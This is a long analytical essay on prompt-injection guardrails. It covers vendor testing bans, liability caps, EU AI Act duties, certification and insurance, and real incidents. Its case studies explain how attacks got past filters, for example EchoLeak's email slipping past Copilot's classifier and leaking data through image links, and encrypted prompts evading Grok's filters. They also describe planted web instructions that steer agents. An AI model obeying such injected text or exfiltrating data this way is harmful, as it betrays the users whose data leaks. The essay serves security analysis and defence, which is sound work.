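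Vendors have some reason to want control over published tests. A customer might test the product with the wrong settings, or a competitor might buy it and publish a slanted comparison. But a complete ban on publishing tests also hides fair ones, while leaving the vendor free to advertise its own. A narrower clause could address the vendor's concerns by requiring publishers to state the version and settings and to give the vendor time to reply.

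Buyers bear the cost of this secrecy. The office trial in the previous section would cost about $22,500. If 40 companies considering the same filter each ran a similar trial, they would spend $900,000 in total, much of it to learn the same things. Most would probably skip the trial and rely on the vendor's figure.

Other terms can restrict the test itself. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." Read literally, that would cover a jailbreak test, but OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, which generates jailbreaks, so it probably expects some testing. A customer planning a serious attack on its own application would still be wise to get written permission. Such terms also affect what the public knows, because they led Young to leave commercial filters out of the comparison of guard models.

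### What could correct the market?

Schulhoff predicts, without giving a date, that the market will correct as companies realise that guardrails can't do what their makers claim. Investors were still backing specialist startups in September 2026. Four forces could help bring about a correction, though some are much more likely to do so than others.

*Reputation* works when customers notice failures and tell others. In this market they seldom notice, and a company that discovers a breach may prefer to keep it quiet. The review site G2 had only one review of Lakera Guard, a five-star one. G2's *Lakera Guard Reviews* says this is too little "to provide buying insight". The reviewer praised the product's protection in general terms and complained about its price and lack of customisation, which users can easily see. Acquisitions make reputation an even poorer guide. Lakera Guard now carries Check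 Point's name, so buyers may judge it by Check Point's record with firewalls.

Buyers can't rely on official-looking listings to judge how well a product stops attacks. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* uses a questionnaire, mostly yes-or-no, about which security controls a service has. The answers can help a buyer check whether a supplier protects its own systems, but a supplier could answer every question truthfully and still sell a filter that misses most attacks.

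*Expert buyers*, such as a bank with its own security testers, can test filters themselves instead of trusting anyone's detection rate. In the lemons example, a good filter creates at most $20,000 a year in value beyond its cost, or $60,000 over a three-year contract. If half the filters are good and a $22,500 trial always identifies them, a buyer will need two trials on average, for $45,000. That is barely worthwhile on a three-year contract and a loss on a one-year contract. Testing is worth more when a breach could cost millions, so large companies with powerful agents have the most reason to do it. Small companies benefit from this testing only if the vendor improves the product for everyone or the large company is free to share what it learned.

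Public benchmarks could spread that cost, but few exist for paid filters. Mozilla.ai maintains a library that lets developers use many guardrails through the same code, and the benchmarks section of its Lakera Guard page reads "No benchmark results recorded yet". Results also go out of date. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that scores for a model with its filters on describe "a moving target", because the developer can retune the filters at any time. Vendors can do the same with any guardrail that runs on their own servers.

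Vendors can also tune their products to a fixed public benchmark. New, secret attacks for each round would reduce this problem, so the plans of laboratories such as NSS Labs are promising. Advertising rules would help too. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, requires anyone who advertises a result to make "clear and correct" statements. A guardrail benchmark could go further and require every published detection rate to appear beside the false positive rate.

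Open code has exposed the most weaknesses so far, because researchers can test a free filter without asking permission. But openness may also put vendors at a disadvantage. Meta's and Protect AI's classifiers repeatedly appear in studies with poor results, while many closed products don't appear at all, so a careless buyer could conclude that the closed ones are better. Attackers can also practise on a free filter, so it may need to be stronger than a closed one to give the same protection.

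Large buyers could improve this situation without waiting for a regulator or a new benchmark. A vendor that wants a three-year contract has good reason to accept a clause letting the customer attack the product and publish the results, along with the version and settings tested. If several large customers insisted on such a clause, vendors with good filters could prove that they work, and smaller companies could read the results for free.

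## Who is responsible when a protected system fails?

When an agent leaks data despite a guardrail, the deployer usually bears most of the loss. Model developers and guardrail vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, and few laws impose a duty on either of them that covers this kind of failure. Whether this is fair depends on who could have prevented the leak most cheaply.

### One leak and four companies

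Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can search customer records and send replies. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions, the guardrail scores it just below the threshold for blocking, and the agent emails 20,000 customer records to an outside address. The leak costs the shop $2 million in investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and lost sales. Six months earlier, an auditor had examined the agent and reported that it had a working guardrail.

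In this invented case, the shop pays $120,000 a year for the model and $60,000 for the guardrail, and it paid $40,000 for the audit.

| | What it controlled | What it promised | What it might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and so how easily an email can redirect the model | Little about the quality of the model's outputs | At most a year's fees, $120,000 |
| Guardrail vendor | The detector, its updates and its default settings | A filter, with no guarantee that it catches every attack | At most a year's fees, $60,000 |
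| Auditor | Its choice of tests and the wording of its report | An opinion on one version at one time | Depends on its contract; here, its $40,000 fee |
| Shop (the deployer) | Which records the agent could open, whom it could email and when a person had to approve | To protect its customers' data | Everything else |

If all three suppliers paid their maximum, the shop would recover $220,000, or 11% of its loss. But it would first have to show that each supplier had broken a promise, which is difficult because they promised so little.

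### What the suppliers agree to pay for

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the service "as is" and must decide whether its outputs suit their purpose, including whether a person should review them first. Anthropic doesn't pay for lost profits, lost data or other indirect losses. For most other losses, its liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows.

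OpenAI promises slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which guarantees that its services will work broadly as documented. The agreement also has a 12-month cap on liability, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of companies' terms, shows that these exceptions still stood in July 2026. OpenAI can also be liable for indirect losses, up to the cap, if it breaks its own security commitments. Those commitments would matter if a thief broke into OpenAI's servers, but probably not if the shop's agent obeyed a stranger's email.

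The terms for OpenAI's ready-made agents, called Dots, are stricter. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for whatever these agents do or share on their behalf, and require customers to set limits for the agents and review their actions.

If the people whose data leaked sued Anthropic, the shop might even have to defend Anthropic, its supplier, and pay any judgment, because customers accept responsibility for claims related to the data they provide. This duty doesn't apply to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach of contract caused the claim. OpenAI's customers make a similar promise about claims related to the applications they build. Neither company caps what a customer may owe under these promises. In return, both companies promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but that wouldn't help with a data leak.

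OpenAI's promise on intellectual property gives the company's filters some legal value, because a customer who switches off or ignores the relevant ones can lose the promise's protection. The shop gets no comparable protection for buying a guardrail against prompt injection.

Both developers also send disputes to arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions usually stay private and don't bind later cases, so other deployers may never learn who paid after a similar leak.

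Cloud providers have long used similar limits. AWS's standard customer agreement has limited liability to 12 months' fees for the service that caused the loss. At Amazon's price of about $150 per million checks, a shop that ran a million checks a month would pay about $1,800 a year for its filter, and that would be the cap if the filter caused the loss. Including the model's fees would raise the cap, but probably not to anywhere near $2 million.

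Some small guardrail vendors explicitly limit their liability for attacks their products miss. Under SafePrompt's *Terms of Service*, a customer hit by an injection that got past the filter can recover at most 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. SovereignShield doesn't guarantee it will catch every attack and refuses liability for indirect losses from a breach "even if the payload passed through" its service. One large claim could bankrupt a company of this size, so a promise to cover more might be worth little.

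Larger vendors limit their responsibility too. In its *Terms of Service*, Check Point, which owns Lakera Guard, accepts no responsibility for outside applications linked to its cloud services. The shop's agent might count as one of those applications.

### Could a guardrail come with a warranty?

Rapid7 (2026), an established security company, offers customers who enrol a limited warranty against breaches. A similar warranty on guardrails could help buyers tell good products from poor ones, because the maker of a poor guardrail would have to pay out more often.

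The invented filters from the discussion of used cars show how this could work. A good filter costs $80,000 a year to supply and lets through 10% of serious attacks, while a poor one costs $20,000 and lets through 60%. Suppose both sell for $100,000, each customer faces one serious attack a year, and the vendor pays *W* dollars for every breach. The yearly profits are:

good filter: 20,000 − 0.1*W*

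poor filter: 80,000 − 0.6*W*

If the payment is $150,000 per breach, the maker of the good filter earns $5,000 per customer and the maker of the poor one loses $10,000, so the maker of the poor filter can't afford to copy the offer.

However, customers in that example notice only one breach in five. To have the same effect, the payment would have to be five times as large, or $750,000. A generous warranty could also make customers careless about what they let their agents do, which the vendor doesn't control. A vendor would therefore have reason to attach conditions, such as limits on the agent's tools.

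### What European law requires

Contracts between companies don't remove the rights of the shop's customers, who never signed them. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, requires the shop to take appropriate security measures and generally to report a leak like this to a regulator within 72 hours. People harmed by a violation can claim compensation. A guardrail may help show that the shop took care, but a regulator could still ask why an agent answering one email had access to 20,000 records.

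The EU's AI Act adds duties for some systems and leaves GDPR in place. It uses "deployer" more narrowly than the security industry does. Under the Act, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it is the product's "provider", and providers bear most of the cybersecurity duties for *high-risk* systems. The shop's email agent would probably not be high-risk, but a tool that screens job applicants generally is, so these duties could cover the recruiter's system that reads a CV with hidden instructions.

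Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err (European Commission, *Article 15*). Prompt injection fits that description, although the article doesn't name it. The article doesn't require a guardrail or set a minimum detection rate. Companies must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but they get little guidance on how secure it must be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, identifies shortcomings in this article and in the rules for general-purpose models, and offers its findings to guide the technical standards that should fill in the details.

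A European Union regulation signed on 8 July 2026 also gave companies more time to comply by postponing the high-risk duties, most of which would have applied from August 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of models (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general models | 2 August 2025 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) in listed uses, such as recruitment | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
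| Cybersecurity (Article 15) in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Written agreements on information and access (Article 25) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | The same two dates as Article 15 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

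The written agreements could give buyers information that guardrail vendors now withhold. A company that builds a high-risk system must agree with each supplier whose model, tool or component goes into it on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The maker of a recruitment tool could use this rule to ask a guardrail vendor for its product's false positive rate or for permission to run an adaptive test. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. The July regulation also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines go into public funds and wouldn't compensate the shop.

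A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over most of the legal duties. The original supplier must then cooperate, for instance by disclosing known ways the system fails. But Steptoe, a law firm, points out that suppliers are exempt from this duty if they expressly ruled out high-risk use, which they can do with one sentence in their documentation.

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* already requires developers of the most capable general models to run and document adversarial tests to find and reduce *systemic* risks, meaning harms large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. A leak at one shop would be unlikely to qualify. The article also requires developers to protect the model and the machines it runs on, which addresses theft or sabotage of the model rather than an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's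 email.

### When is an advertised detection rate illegal?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products. Companies need reasonable evidence for their claims when they make them, and a disclaimer in the small print doesn't excuse a misleading headline.

In 2025, the Commission accused a company called Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The Commission said Workado had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. The company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. Guardrails are often text classifiers too, and Young found a similar fall in accuracy when testing guard models on unfamiliar prompts.

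A vendor that advertised "99% of attacks blocked" after testing its product only against a list of old attacks could face the same complaint. A precise statement about one test, such as F5's 98.36%, is much harder to challenge, even if it leaves out the false positive rate. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. A rival vendor could sue over false advertising. The shop could sue its vendor for its losses, but the vendor would probably point to the disclaimers in the contract.

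Proposals in Congress for outside testing focus on model developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Testers might check how readily the shop's model follows instructions in an email, but the tests wouldn't cover which customer records the shop had let its agent open.

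### Does a guardrail count as evidence of safety?

An auditor can check that a safeguard exists, that someone tests it regularly, or that it resists attacks. Any of these very different findings can be labeled "certified".

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors assess whether technical safeguards are in place, and they review existing reports, such as SOC 2 reports on a company's security controls. A filter that misses most attacks is still "in place". A SOC 2 report may show that a developer manages passwords and staff access well without helping auditors judge whether its model will obey a hidden instruction.

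A draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies companies' security practices, is better than a check for a filter's presence because it is more demanding. A company would have to test its AI systems at least once a year, for example by red teaming, and then take the measures it considers necessary. But a company whose systems did very badly on the test could still meet the requirement by responding to the results.

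AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, a startup that connects certification with insurance. The requirements summarised in AIUC-1's *Security* include quarterly adversarial tests by outsiders, monitoring for attacks and a real-time input filter, so a guardrail alone is not enough to pass. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a company fix gaps in its practices, then tests the working system for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls before a full audit. BSI, an established certification company, can audit the customer's policies and operational controls, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains.

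AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025), "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." The comparison supports outside testing, but AIUC is less independent than a crash-test laboratory because it wrote the standard, helps customers meet it, runs the technical tests and arranges insurance. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, warns that the standard is a commercial project of one small company. BSI adds some independence by auditing policies and controls, but it doesn't repeat AIUC's attack tests.

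### What insurers accept

Insurance could make certification more reliable because someone loses money when a certified agent fails. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to obtain a policy based on AIUC-1. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the policy, which covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up answers. If those insurers bear most of the losses while AIUC earns fees from certification, AIUC has less reason to be strict. It would still need the insurers' support, which it could lose after a few expensive mistakes.

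The AIUC-1 certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Even if an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. An insurer can accept that risk if it sets the right premium and limits its payments, so a certificate can satisfy an insurer without proving that an attack will fail.

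The shop's ordinary business insurance may not cover the agent. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Cyber insurance is more likely to pay for a data leak, but its terms vary. The shop would need to check the payment limit, the exclusions and any safeguards it has promised to keep running.

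A company can lose its cover over a promise of that kind. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A similar dispute could easily arise over a guardrail. A company might truthfully tell its insurer that it has installed Google's Model Armor without realising that the filter is only recording attacks, not blocking them, which is the default in one set-up.

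Test reports from model developers also need careful reading. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI staff, explains that the company chooses the testers, the main areas to test and the version that testers see. Early versions may lack safeguards that OpenAI adds before release, so a result may not describe the model a customer eventually uses. Testing early is sensible because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Before relying on such a report, the shop's auditor should check which version was tested and whether anyone tried attacks through email.

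Specialists seem to agree that auditing methods need more work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects using input from more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for high-quality red teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells auditing and red teaming and could benefit from the recommendations. RAND, a research institute whose staff co-wrote the paper, had reviewers check specifically for bias.

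### Who could have prevented the leak most cheaply?

Scholars of accident law often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The shop could have limited each search to the records of the customer it was answering. If the engineering cost $10,000, it would have been a cheap way to reduce a leak of 20,000 records to one or none. Neither the developer nor the guardrail vendor could have done this, because neither knew which records the agent needed. In Gekker and colleagues' ranking, frameworks for agents' permissions came third in importance, well above auditing protocols.

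The best case for leaving most of the loss with deployers is that they can reduce it. Testing tools can help them find excessive permissions, filters can stop some attacks, and insurance can spread part of the remaining cost. If developers had to cover every customer's full losses, they would probably raise prices for everyone, including customers who had restricted their agents carefully. They might also forbid useful applications because they couldn't check each customer's setup.

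But the shop can't retrain the model to stop confusing a stranger's text with its user's instructions. Suppose the shop has a 10% chance of such a leak each year, and the developer could halve it with better training. That would be worth $100,000 a year to the shop (5% of the $2 million loss), but would save the developer at most $6,000 in liability (5% of the $120,000 cap). Across 10,000 similar customers, the benefit would be $1 billion a year and the developer's saving at most $60 million. A $200 million training project would be well worth doing, but the developer's saving in liability wouldn't cover its cost.

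Competition gives developers another reason to make their models more resistant to attack. Some models resisted attacks better than others in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and a deployer could choose its model on that basis. But a model that passes a static test can still fail an adaptive one, so customers need adaptive results to compare models properly. Until those results are routinely available, a developer may gain more customers by making its model faster or cheaper than by making it harder to hijack.

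Developers should carry more of the responsibility for how easily outsiders can redirect a model, and deployers for how much damage a redirected agent can do. Standard contracts leave the deployer with nearly all the responsibility for both. Buying a guardrail changes little, because its supplier also limits its liability to a low amount.

A large customer could negotiate a fairer split of losses. It might ask the developer to include an adaptive attack success rate in its documentation, which could make the figure an enforceable promise under a warranty like OpenAI's. It could also ask for a higher cap on losses when attacks succeed more often than documented. With a $1 million cap, halving the risk in the shop's case could save the developer up to $50,000 a year instead of $6,000. The shop would still bear at least half of a $2 million loss, so it would have a strong reason to restrict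 which records its agent can open.

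## Do these products raise or lower real security?

A guardrail usually lowers the risk for a deployer that installs it and changes nothing else. It can raise the risk if the deployer trusts it enough to give an agent more power, or buys it instead of restricting which data the agent can open. Researchers have measured how many attacks guardrails stop but seem not to have studied how having one changes a deployer's behaviour, so the effect on real losses is unknown.

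### Many real attacks are still crude

Filters do best against crude attacks, which seem to be the most common kind on the open web. Google searched for hidden instructions to AI systems in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Many were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or notes telling AI agents to stay away. Others were meant to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

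The search method may exaggerate how crude attacks are, because Google began by looking for well-known phrases. It would have missed a subtler injection, such as a false claim that the head of department has approved a refund. The archive also leaves out most social media. The threat is growing, with the malicious category rising by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

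A filter can also help by slowing attackers down. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If a filter recognises some of the failed attempts, the deployer has a reason to suspend the sender. Stopping attackers after ten attempts instead of a hundred would have roughly halved their success rate. Suspended attackers could return under another name, but that takes time.

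Schulhoff doubts that delay deters anyone, because participants in live contests kept going when a guardrail slowed them down. But contestants can win prizes and don't risk arrest, whereas a criminal may prefer an easier target. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. It also warns that AI agents are making attacks cheaper to run, so slowing attackers down may become less useful each year.

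### What Mindgard found in Cursor

Sales of security products also pay for research, some of which helps people who never buy anything. On 14 July 2026, Mindgard disclosed a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor with more than seven million users. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, opening a project folder on Windows could make Cursor run, without warning, a malicious program planted in the folder. An attacker could use this to take over a developer's computer.

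Mindgard had reported the flaw privately to Cursor on 15 December 2025. After Mindgard publicly appealed for a contact, Cursor's security chief blamed a fault in the company's automated handling of reports and invited Mindgard to resubmit the flaw through Cursor's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Mindgard did, and objected when the report came back marked "out of scope". HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, then reopened the report and reproduced the flaw. Cursor kept releasing new versions without a fix.

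Once the flaw was public, a Cursor spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was addressing it, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor argued that customers are responsible for which projects they open, and that the risk was limited to Windows users who opened a folder already containing the malicious program. It also pointed to an optional setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. But it accepted blame for not replying to Mindgard sooner.

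Mindgard answered in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that the setting is off by default and disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It added that makers of other developer tools had treated the same kind of flaw as theirs to fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. In August, Cursor changed the editor so that the planted program no longer runs. In Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a staff member confirmed the change and accepted criticism of how the company communicates such problems.

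The timing suggests that publication prompted the fix, which came within seven weeks of the article after seven months of private reports had produced nothing. Publication also gave attackers the details before users could protect themselves, and it brought Mindgard attention that helps it sell testing. The flaw didn't involve prompt injection, so a guardrail wouldn't have stopped it. The case is a good argument for paying people to look for flaws, but it isn't evidence that the products funding those people are effective.

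### When the filter was there and the attack got through

EchoLeak is the best-documented failure of a filter in a widely used product. Aim Labs, the research arm of the guardrail maker Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outside attacker only had to email an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could pass confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

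Microsoft had several safeguards in place. A classifier checked for prompt injections before text reached the model, but the email looked like ordinary business correspondence and got through. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some formats. The web page also blocked images from unapproved sites, but Aim Labs found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the data on. The attack could also keep any mention of the malicious email out of Copilot's answer, so a log of what the model had read would have been one of the few signs of the attack.

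Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it that May and has confirmed that it affected no customers, so EchoLeak was only a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the classifier would have flagged a crude version of the email. Aim Labs also had to work to get around the other safeguards, since earlier versions of the attack needed the victim to click a link or accept an invitation. The filters made the attack harder, but they didn't stop a skilled team. Ravia ends by recommending Aim's own new guardrail against such attacks but gives no test results for it.

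Public accounts of later cases are less detailed. Two are machine-written summaries in an incident database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes how researchers got past the AI guardrails in Grafana, a data-monitoring tool, in a way that exposed financial and customer information. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which leaked data despite their safety mechanisms. All three companies have fixed the flaws.

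Adversa AI, one of the smallest startups in the market, found that a web page could make the assistant Grok send a user's chats to an attacker. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the researchers believe filters miss the attack because the filters scan text as it arrives, when the instructions are still encrypted. Grok's maker learned of the flaw in June 2026, and the attack still worked when journalists wrote about it in August.

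### Has a filter ever prevented a real loss?

None of these accounts includes a case in which a filter was shown to protect someone from a real attacker. Such a case would be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that an attacker sent the text, that the filter blocked it, and that the attack would otherwise have worked. Companies rarely investigate the last point, and prevented thefts seldom make the news, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against filters. The evidence in their favour comes from experiments, such as the one in which Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model blocked nearly all of one attacker's otherwise successful attacks.

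A deployer could collect better evidence by replaying a random sample of blocked messages against an isolated, unfiltered copy of its system that contains invented data. Suppose a filter blocks 5,000 messages in a year, and 4 of the 200 sampled succeed against the copy. The filter probably stopped about 100 attacks that would have worked, although with such a small sample the true number could easily be from 30 to 250. This would cost far less than a full adaptive test, because the attackers have already written the attacks.

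### Costs that aren't on the invoice

A guardrail can take money and attention from more useful security measures. One online shop's agent leaked customer records even though the shop had a filter, which cost six times as much a year as it would have cost to limit each search to one customer. The shop could have afforded both, but a small security team may have time for only one project, and installing a filter is easier than working out which records every agent needs.

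The filter is also another place where data can leak, because it reads every email, prompt and answer it checks. If an outside vendor hosts it, that vendor receives all this text and may keep some of it in logs. Deployers can run some filters on their own machines and delete the logs quickly, but deleting logs leaves them with less evidence to investigate an attack.

Filters also block harmless work. Most of the matches in Google's first searches were research papers, blog posts and security articles that discussed prompt injection. A company's security staff read this kind of material, so a simple filter would hinder them the most.

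Attackers can also trigger a block on purpose. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes hackers who put text about nuclear weapons into a malicious program. They presumably hoped an AI tool examining the program would refuse to continue. Defenders who use such tools should treat a refusal as a warning sign, and never as evidence that the program is safe.

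### When confidence cancels the protection

Schulhoff writes that guardrails "likely make you overconfident". Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive, warns of "a false sense of protection" in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. He compares guardrails to website firewalls, which are useful but which no sensible company would rely on alone. InfoQ reported that the first of five security myths Katharine Jarmul listed at a 2025 conference in Munich was that guardrails will protect us.

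A simple model shows when overconfidence would outweigh the protection. Let *d* be the share of losses that a filter would prevent if nothing else changed. Suppose the deployer, trusting the filter, raises the stakes by a factor *m*, for instance by letting an agent open *m* times as many records. If losses grow in proportion, then:

new losses = *m*(1 − *d*) × old losses

The filter reduces losses only if *m* is less than 1/(1 − *d*), the break-even point in the last column. The numbers are illustrative, with losses before the filter set to 1.

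| Share of losses prevented (*d*) | Losses if stakes stay the same | Losses if stakes triple | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 |

In this model, an exaggerated claim does damage by encouraging a deployer to choose a higher *m*. Suppose a deployer believes its filter prevents 90% of losses, so it raises the stakes tenfold and expects losses to stay where they were. If the filter really prevents 50%, losses rise fivefold.

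Published tests give only a rough idea of *d* because they count successful attacks, not the money lost. In Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests with a Gemini agent, filters prevented between 6% and 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, protecting Vicuna, prevented 96% of them against one attacker and 14% against another. A deployer could raise the stakes almost 25-fold before cancelling the benefit of 96% prevention, but with 6% prevention, a 7% increase would more than cancel it.

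Evidence on *m* is even scarcer. The warnings about overconfidence are based on experience, and Garraghan and Schulhoff sell testing and training that compete with guardrails for the same budgets. A researcher could measure *m* by recording what companies let their agents do before and after they install a filter, then comparing the change with the change at similar companies that didn't buy one. The comparison matters because many companies are giving their agents more power anyway. *m* might even be below 1 for some buyers, if they see frequent attacks in the filter's logs and become more careful.

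A company can still benefit overall when its losses rise. Suppose it triples the stakes because it has a filter with a *d* of 50%, and its expected losses rise from $100,000 to $150,000 a year. If the more powerful agent is worth an extra $80,000, the company still comes out $30,000 ahead. But customers whose data leaks may get none of that gain, and the harm to them may not appear in the company's accounts.

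### Does a chatbot without tools need a guardrail?

Schulhoff claims that these attacks are no concern in 99% of cases but gives no data. The claim is based partly on the argument that a chatbot without tools gives its user only text that is available elsewhere. Schulhoff adds that a chatbot that looks up documents is safe if the company has set its data permissions properly, and that an agent that runs code is safe if it works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, with no access to outside data.

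Some simple chatbots have proved riskier than that. Researchers found that Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, could give attackers session cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to a website. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), this might have let attackers into the company's systems. The security firm Quarkslab combined a prompt injection against a chatbot with ordinary web flaws and gained administrator access.

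Lenovo's case depended on a web page that could run code from the chatbot's answer. The standard fix is to display the answer as plain text, which works whatever the model writes. A guardrail could only have estimated which answers were dangerous. These cases suggest that such chatbots can do harm, but they are weak evidence for guardrails. Schulhoff also says that most prompt injection flaws come from poor security practice in general.

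Eurostar's chatbot had a guardrail. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* calls the design sensible on paper but reports that the company's servers enforced it weakly. Testers from Pen Test Partners could steer the chatbot's answers and run scripts in the chat window. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they were not working for Eurostar, and they allege that the company likened their disclosure to blackmail. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. It says customers' information stayed behind a login, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. If so, the chatbot's lack of access to that information limited the damage when the guardrail failed.

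Schulhoff's advice about chatbots that look up documents is harder to defend, because Copilot was such a system when Aim Labs found EchoLeak. Proper permissions would not have prevented the attack. It used only material that the employee had permission to read, and although Copilot couldn't send email on its own, the data left through the web address of an image in its answer.

Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* gives a better test of which deployments are at risk. The danger arises when one system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A chatbot that answers questions from a shop's public help pages has no private data to leak. It could still quote a wrong price, and a filter with narrow rules might help with that, as Schulhoff accepts. The office's email assistant meets all three conditions. Schulhoff's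 99% would be about right only if one deployment in 100 were like the email assistant, but many companies want assistants because they can read private data and act on it.

### Limiting what an attack can do

In the model above, a filter raises *d*, while tighter permissions lower *m*. An agent that can open a tenth as many records has an *m* of 0.1, so expected losses fall by 90% without any filter. The attacker's skill with words doesn't change this figure, because ordinary software enforces the limit.

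However, a limit has to cover every route by which data can leave. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, describes how Atlassian's assistant could leak documents despite an organisation-wide control on web searches. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email assistant that leaked the contents of dozens of sensitive messages. Superhuman had let the assistant load images from a Google address, and a different Google service at the same address could store data for an attacker. The company treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

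Designs such as CaMeL, which researchers published in 2025, go further by keeping outsiders' text from choosing an agent's actions. If the office manager asks for a summary of the morning's messages, it works roughly like this:

1. One model sees only the manager's request and writes a short program: fetch the messages, summarise them, show the result.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
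3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks whether the rules let that tool use data from that source.

A planted instruction to mark the deadline reminder as read has no effect, because the program contains no such step. Schulhoff's post originally claimed that CaMeL fails when a task requires both reading and sending email. In February 2026, Schulhoff added a note that the claim had misdescribed the design and that the attack doesn't work against CaMeL.

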